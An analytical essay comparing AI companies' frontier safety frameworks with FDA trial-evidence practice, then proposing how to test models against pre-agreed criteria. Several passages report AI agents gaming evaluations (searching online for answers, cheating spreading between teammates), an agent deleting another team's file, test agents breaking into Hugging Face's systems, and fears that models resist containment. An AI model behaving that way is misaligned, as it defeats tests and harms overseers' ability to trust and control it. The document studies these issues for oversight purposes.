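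Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. Google DeepMind may then accept the remaining risk after considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what similar models are already available. It recommends a security level for each threshold but may decide that a different level is adequate. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective analysis.

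OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. In 2025 it had not yet decided what the Critical safeguards should be, and the framework required it to "halt further development" of any model at that level until it had specified them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap at the time. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

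OpenAI's model Astra reached that level in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

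Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to delay the release, hold back some large training runs and add much more monitoring. Whether it kept to the halting clause depends on when the threshold counts as crossed. If that was 1 September, the safeguards were ready. If it was early August, a strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards, but it stopped only part. The promised update was also late. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work.

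An outsider would also struggle to check the finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The announcement reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, an improvement on 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI did not state what score would have been too low. If refusals were the only safeguard and each try were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including filters and account monitoring, so the attacker's actual chance should be lower. Without a risk model, nobody can work out how much lower it needs to be.

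### Loosened and rewritten commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It cited a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

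Some firm promises remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one and it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions require knowledge that companies rarely have about one another. In a close race with secretive rivals, both promises might never apply, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

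GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a fairly sympathetic view, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That is a fair point, since a promise that everyone expects the company to break has little value. But the old promise also gave employees and outsiders something to hold the company to. A statement of plans gives them less, and a company under pressure to release a model may find a plan easier to change than a promise.

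Anthropic had already loosened its testing rules in October 2024. The first version of its policy, from 2023, specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities (1 percent) and required a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements, such as matching the effort it expects from real attackers. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. These reasons are plausible, and matching a determined attacker could well take more than 1 percent. But the new standard is harder to audit, because it depends on a judgment about how much effort attackers would make, whereas an auditor could have checked the old figure against the computing records.

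The changes went in different directions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its outside trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Google's April revision added "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment when the possible harm is significant but not yet severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI member, welcomes this addition but notes that the tracked and critical levels for biological and similar weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not clearly distinguish. Google's framework also does not specify who can block a deployment.

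### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

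Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help much less with analysing and evaluating risk, where combining the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 28 percent.

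That category includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining it. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. They argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one, but that outsiders can't easily examine an unstated tolerance or notice when it rises. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

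The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. It recommends change logs that give reasons, so that readers can tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic's changelog helps outsiders find the loosened rules and judge the reasons for them. Many companies also qualified their commitments on important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make a commitment hard to break.

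The scores need some caution because one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work from which the criteria come, so the group is judging companies against its own ideal. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Scoring also involves judgement, and the 2026 revisions changed some of the frameworks. These limits do little to weaken the finding about risk tolerance, which any reader can check by looking for a probability in the three frameworks above.

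### The case for thresholds in words

Developers have reasonable arguments for describing thresholds in words. One is that tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and because a fixed test may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. Google DeepMind argues that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier.

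Anthropic's attempt to define its threshold for automated research in numbers supports this argument. To meet the threshold, the pace of AI progress would have to double, so that two years' progress happened in one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure of computing power and efficiency, it would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9). It would also have to be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, was a substantial cause of the doubling. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. One difficulty was whether to count progress that stays steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided not to, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

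Stating a risk as a number can also do harm if the number is a guess. If a company wrote that its model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to cause an epidemic, readers might mistake the guess for a measurement, as some did with the early reactor studies.

These are good reasons not to freeze a particular test or pretend to know a probability, but weaker reasons to leave the tolerated level of harm unstated. A company could change its tests every month and still say how many deaths, at what likelihood, it is trying to prevent. It could also announce the passing score for each test before running it, as OpenAI's framework describes for its automated tests. Publishing the assumptions behind a poor risk estimate at least lets others find the mistake. In the fraud example, someone who knew about automated calling could see at once that 200 attempts was too low.

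### Training, internal use and release

A threshold that applies only at public release gives no protection during the months when developers use their models internally to write code, run experiments and train other models. Internal use exposes the public less, which is a good reason to be less strict about customer misuse, so Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that can speed up AI research, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal use, but not to further development. Its requirements for protecting models against theft apply more widely.

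Anthropic thinks that in the near term, serious sabotage by a model itself is most likely to happen inside AI companies, because a model working there could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. Its risk reports therefore cover some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and by then the model may have been in use for weeks.

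Unreleased models have already caused harm. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It now monitors training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

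In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the models, so it is hard to know how widely employees share these fears.

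A company could satisfy a criterion that applies only at release by keeping its model internal. This would prevent misuse by the public but do nothing about sabotage, theft or an escape during testing, and it could leave the company with abilities that nobody outside can examine. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

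Testers have to run a model to test it, so banning all internal use until it has passed every test would be impractical. A more workable rule would set separate conditions for running a model in isolation, letting employees use it and releasing it. OpenAI has moved towards this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before employees could use it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

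In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further still, proposing that developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

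## How drug regulators and companies agree on evidence before a trial

OpenAI reported how often Astra refused harmful requests but did not state what score would have been too low. By contrast, before its main trial begins, a company testing a new medicine in the United States normally writes down what it will measure, in how many patients, and what result will count as success. It often discusses this plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The practice took most of the twentieth century to develop, and Congress strengthened the law mainly after a scandal or a disaster.

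### From labels to proof

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 followed magazine exposés of patent medicines, and it mostly regulated labels. Makers had to list eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium, but did not have to show that a drug was safe or effective. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act banned false statements about a medicine's contents, but not false claims that it cured cancer. Congress responded by banning therapeutic claims made with intent to defraud, which was very hard to prove. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes the case of Banbar, a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail. The maker showed the court grateful letters from customers, and officials produced death certificates showing that some of the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

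In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous relative of antifreeze and sold it without testing it on animals or people. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The FDA could act against it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had stalled in Congress, and the deaths hastened its passage, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The 1938 act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

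The 1938 act did not require evidence that a drug worked, although researchers soon had a good way to get such evidence. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues published a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, so they chose at random which patients received it. Random assignment prevents doctors from giving a new drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 patients who did not receive it.

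Drug companies were slow to adopt the method. They commonly gave samples to doctors and sent the doctors' replies to the FDA. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled a typical reply: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Senator Estes Kefauver exposed this kind of testing in hearings on drug prices that began in the late 1950s, but Congress passed a law only after another disaster.

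Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because there was too little evidence that it was safe. The American licensee still distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, and the FDA identified 17 affected births, according to the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, called this "a revolutionary requirement". Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Kefauver's hearings had already made the case for that requirement, and the disaster gave it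 enough support in Congress to pass.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty expert panels reviewed about 3,400 of them and found that only 12 percent were effective for everything their makers claimed. After further analysis and many disputes, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved in those years were ineffective, and it removed more than 1,000 products.

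Congress had not defined "adequate and well-controlled". The FDA did so largely because of this review, as makers of condemned drugs were demanding formal hearings that could have gone on for years. In 1969 it issued a rule that described a well-controlled study and required a company that wanted a hearing to produce positive results from at least two such studies. Few of the old studies came close to meeting this standard, and by the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of requests. The rule gave regulators a checkable standard for whether a drug works, 63 years after the first federal drug law and 21 years after Hill's trial. For most of those 21 years, regulators had a good way to measure whether drugs worked but no duty to use it. Legislators are now writing duties for AI before anyone has equally reliable tests.

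### What a company fixes in advance

Three parts of a modern trial plan matter most here. The primary endpoint is the one outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as heart attacks within three years. The sample size is the number of patients. The analysis plan states how statisticians will compare the groups, including how they will handle patients who drop out. Patients who feel worse may stop taking a drug, and leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is.

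Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack within three years, and a company hopes that its drug will reduce this to 8 percent. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect, and regulators will tolerate a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug appears to work. A standard formula combines these two chances into the factor 7.85 and gives the number of patients needed in each group:

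7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

If the drug reduced the heart attack rate only to 9 percent, the company would need about 13,500 patients in each group. To choose a sample size, the company therefore has to state how large a benefit it expects, and the regulator can object that the benefit is too small to matter or too large to believe.

Fixing the endpoint before the trial prevents the company from choosing a more favorable one later. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

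Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered the primary outcomes of all the later trials in a public database before publishing the results, but had not done so for any of the earlier trials. In 12 of the later trials, another heart-related outcome improved significantly, so the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000 if researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards.

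Registration may not explain all of this result. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect, and that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. In their list of trials, funding for 18 of the 25 later ones began before 2000, when the database opened, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through. The earlier trials also tended to measure outcomes that were easier to improve. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, and only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that sort.

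### A written agreement

Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, in which the two sides agree in writing on the design of a trial that could support approval. The company normally meets the FDA first, then submits the full plan with specific questions, which the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers the critical elements of the trial, such as who may enter, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. A trial that has already started does not normally qualify. If the two sides can't agree, the company may still run the trial, at the risk that the FDA won't accept it as support for approval.

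The agreement settles whether the trial is a fair test, but it does not guarantee approval. The trial may fail, the drug may turn out to be harmful, or the FDA may decide that one trial isn't enough. It does protect the company from the FDA changing its mind about the design. After the trial begins, the design can change only if both sides agree in writing, or if the head of the reviewing division finds that a major scientific issue has since emerged that bears directly on whether the drug is safe or works.

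The FDA can rescind an agreement over issues such as new data that cast doubt on the trial's endpoint, a safety problem with the drug or related drugs, a change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, or false or missing information in the company's request. It must explain its reasons and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal. A company that departs from the agreed plan loses the agreement's protection. The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 percent of them.

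One of the exceptions involved Amarin, which makes a purified fish oil called Vascepa. The FDA had agreed to a trial that measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and in 2011 Amarin announced that the drug had met its target. In October 2013 the FDA revoked the agreement because it no longer considered lower triglycerides sufficient evidence that the drug reduced heart risk in the trial's patients, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). In three large trials, other drugs that improve blood fats had failed to prevent heart disease in people already taking statins. The FDA's advisers had voted 9 to 2 to wait for a trial that counted heart attacks and strokes, according to a blog post from the medical journal NEJM.

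Amarin had done what it agreed to do, but the FDA went back on the agreement. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every such reversal makes the scheme less valuable, especially when the trial is finished or nearly so. But keeping the agreement would have meant approving a drug based on triglyceride levels, a measurement the FDA had good reason to distrust. In the larger trial, reported in 2018, patients taking Vascepa had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events than those taking the placebo, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit. Even if the drug works as well as it seemed to, the triglyceride results available in 2013 could not have shown that.

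### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally wanted two positive trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, its chance of passing two independent trials is much smaller:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

This holds only if the company reports every trial. A company that ran four trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two would have about a 1 in 275 chance of success.

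In February 2026 the FDA made one trial its default for approval, a change Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They accept the arithmetic but argue that it describes a world where companies test inert substances. Today's developers usually know how a drug acts in the body and can track its effects through blood tests and other markers, so the FDA will combine one good trial with confirmatory evidence of that kind.

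How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs that reach a final trial work. The table uses 1,000 hypothetical drugs and a 90 percent chance that each trial detects a drug that works.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
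| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | Below 0.1% |

If half the candidates work, dropping the second trial means approving 45 more good drugs and about 12 more useless ones, which many patients might accept. If only a tenth work, it means approving 9 more good drugs and 22 more useless ones. The argument for one trial is therefore strongest when the biology is well understood, and Prasad and Makary reserve the right to demand more when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the outcome is short-term or indirect, or when the trial has a flaw.

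They also point out that two trials can share a weakness. If both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, the second repeats the first one's mistake. They hope reviewers will examine a single trial more closely. Cost is another reason. They estimate that one pivotal trial (a trial meant to support approval) costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years.

The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

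The way the FDA made the change is harder to defend. It issued no formal guidance or rule, and both officials had left by June, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026). *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials also had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Clinical Supply Leader's trade column of 3 December, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still treats one trial as the standard. But a company planning a development programme of seven years or more can't rely heavily on a journal article that the next commissioner could disown.

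### When the endpoint misleads

Waiting for deaths or heart attacks takes years, so companies often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour. A surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they reasonably believed that irregular beats lead to sudden death. A trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs more than doubled them. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* reports that those who took it with a statin had 25 percent more cardiovascular events and 58 percent more deaths than those on the statin alone.

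During the AIDS epidemic, dying patients demanded drugs sooner than full trials could deliver them. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. This is a sensible arrangement for people who can't wait, provided the company finishes the trial and the FDA acts on a bad result.

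Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab strained the agreement between regulators and companies about evidence. The company stopped its two main trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to decline slightly more slowly than those on placebo, but patients in the other did not. The FDA's advisers voted heavily against relying on the favourable trial. In June 2021 the FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Three of the advisers resigned in response.

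The planned primary endpoint for aducanumab was a score for memory and daily functioning. When those results were contradictory, the FDA turned to a surrogate, amyloid clearance, on which it already knew the drug did well. Choosing an endpoint in advance is meant to prevent such a switch. Amyloid may have some value as a guide, because lecanemab, a later drug that clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline in a proper trial. But that result came after the FDA had made its decision. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial. By then, Congress had allowed the FDA to require that such trials be under way before accelerated approval, and had made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail them.

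Surrogate endpoints are also common outside accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use based on a surrogate endpoint, and regular approval does not automatically require the company to confirm the benefit.

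### Harms that appear after sale

Even a well-run trial can miss a serious side effect. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain harm, the harm probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, by the same statistics that apply to failure-free flight hours. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 could suffer it.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, caused heart attacks. These are so common that a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a drug. A large trial in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found 1.5 serious cardiovascular events per 100 patients a year with Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck then withdrew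 the drug, which tens of millions of people had taken.

Companies had been required to report adverse events since 1962, but such reports are poor at revealing a rise in a common illness because they include no comparison group. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require new safety studies and label changes after approval, and to restrict how doctors prescribe risky drugs. It also told the FDA to build a monitoring system, now called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of patients. Sentinel can compare people who take a drug with similar people who don't. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the groups may differ in ways the records don't show.

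These powers make it safer to approve a drug on less evidence. In support of their one-trial policy, Prasad and Makary cite plans to collect more data after approval. But companies can more easily neglect duties that are due after approval. Kaplan found that sponsors took longer on average to post their trial results than the one year the law allows.

### The charge of delay

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. He counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a previously unsold active ingredient) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A statistical model based on the size of the drug market predicted about 41 a year without the law. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones,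 and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman found a net loss from the law even when he used expert ratings of the drugs instead of the market's judgment. This addresses the objection that Congress wanted fewer new drugs because so many of the old ones did not work. It is harder to answer the objection that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 shortly before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to market conditions, but his model uses only 15 years of data. His estimate also leaves out any effect on safety, which is a large omission because the law followed thalidomide.

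The comparison with Britain is better evidence for Peltzman. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71, and a worldwide shortage of good ideas would not explain that change. The law probably slowed the arrival of new drugs considerably. It is much less certain whether patients were worse off overall, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether regulators approve or reject drugs too readily. Officials may well lean towards rejection, because it is usually easier to identify the victims of a bad drug than the people who die waiting for a good one.

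Some of the delay had little to do with the standard of evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for commitments on how quickly it would decide. Review times fell from around two years to about one over the next decade, while companies still had to show that their drugs worked. The FDA believes the argument about delay then faded, but it is not a neutral judge, and the fees make it partly dependent on the companies it regulates.

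Agreeing on a criterion early can also save time. In June 2020, months before anyone had results, the FDA told developers that a COVID-19 vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective. Governments paid for factories in advance, and trials produced results unusually quickly because the virus was spreading fast. In November, Pfizer and BioNTech reported that 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, making the vaccine about 95 percent effective. The FDA authorised it on 11 December, three weeks after the companies applied.

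## Testing an AI model against an agreed criterion

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. If a developer and a regulator agree on the test plan before anyone sees a score, as drug companies and the FDA do, neither can easily dispute the result afterwards. Much of this practice carries over from medicine, but an AI model, unlike a drug, may change after approval, has a wide range of uses, and may detect that it is being tested.

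### Writing the plan

In the invented fraud example, losses stayed tolerable only if the safeguard let at most a third of would-be fraudsters get help from the model, so the test has to check that limit. Suppose 100 testers each pose as a fraudster for a day. In their plan, the two sides have to agree on who the testers are, which tools they may use and what counts as getting help.

They also have to decide whether the developer may see the tasks beforehand. The security company Gray Swan publishes how AI models do in safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder to train a model to the test, but the developer has to trust that the tasks are fair. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample tasks, and keep the other tasks private until the test is over.

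A pass mark that allows 33 out of 100 fraudsters through is too lenient. A safeguard that lets slightly more than a third of fraudsters through would pass nearly half the time by luck. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the pass mark has to be 25.

Real criminals may also be more skilful or more patient than the testers. The regulator might allow for this by adding a safety margin, testing against a limit of a quarter instead of a third, which lowers the pass mark to 17. Hiring more testers would reduce the effect of luck but would not make the testers more like criminals, so the plan has to deal with the two problems separately.

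| Fraudsters the safeguard really lets through | Chance of passing with a mark of 25 | Chance of passing with a mark of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 91% | 27% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 33% | 5% | Below 0.1% |

A safeguard that lets 20 percent through is well within the criterion but would fail the stricter test almost three-quarters of the time. With 1,000 testers and a pass mark adjusted to match, the same safeguard would pass about 98 percent of the time. The developer can weigh the cost of a larger test against the risk of failing unfairly, but only if the two sides have set the numbers first.

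### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5 percent of attempts. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 50.

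The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has seen a similar effect with computing power. Standard tests limit the computing power available to an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself). When AISI raised the limits, agents solved harder tasks, and its estimate of how fast frontier models were improving also changed.

A plan should therefore specify the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and the skill of the testers. If nobody knows how much attackers will spend, the two sides could agree to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. That would be expensive, but an auditor could check it.

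Agents sometimes get the right answer by breaking the rules, which makes them seem more capable than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked did this in its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for a solution. GPT-5.4 tried it in 67 of 475 runs, or 14 percent, as 茄子 reported in *最新安全评估报告* (2026), and the lowest rate among the five was 7.8 percent. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards was not much use, since they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

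NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds information that a realistic setting would not offer. It had human reviewers confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. Once reviewers find a contaminated run, they still need a rule in the test plan for handling it. Otherwise, whoever scores the test can decide after seeing the result whether to count the run as a failure, drop it or repeat it.

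### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model gets through 300 runs without a failure. By the zero-failure rule from aviation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. At a million uses a day, that allows:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 failures a day

This is an upper limit, and the real number of failures may be far lower. But to show that there will be less than one failure a day, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure. They might manage that with short questions that a computer can mark, but not with tasks that take an agent all day or need an expert to grade.

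Gray Swan's tracker, which opened on 1 December 2026, shows how much uncertainty a well-organised test can leave. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

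Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If a regulator had set a limit of 5 percent, the model's average would have met it, but its true rate could still have been higher than the limit.

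The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, the same as a model that cheats 4 percent of the time in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see the first model cheat constantly.

Gray Swan sets no pass mark, so it ranks models but doesn't certify any of them. Even at the lowest cheating rate, a model would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the cheating. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

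### Where the drug trial stops being a guide

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version, came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. Few large drug trials could finish in that time. A model's abilities can also change without a new version, when its developer adds tools or lets it use more computation per answer. An evaluation plan should therefore list the changes that require a new test.

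The 300-run calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test, which is seldom true of a general-purpose model. For example, most tests of a single agent miss how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low cheating rate for a model working alone, while a customer who ran it in teams could see a much higher one.

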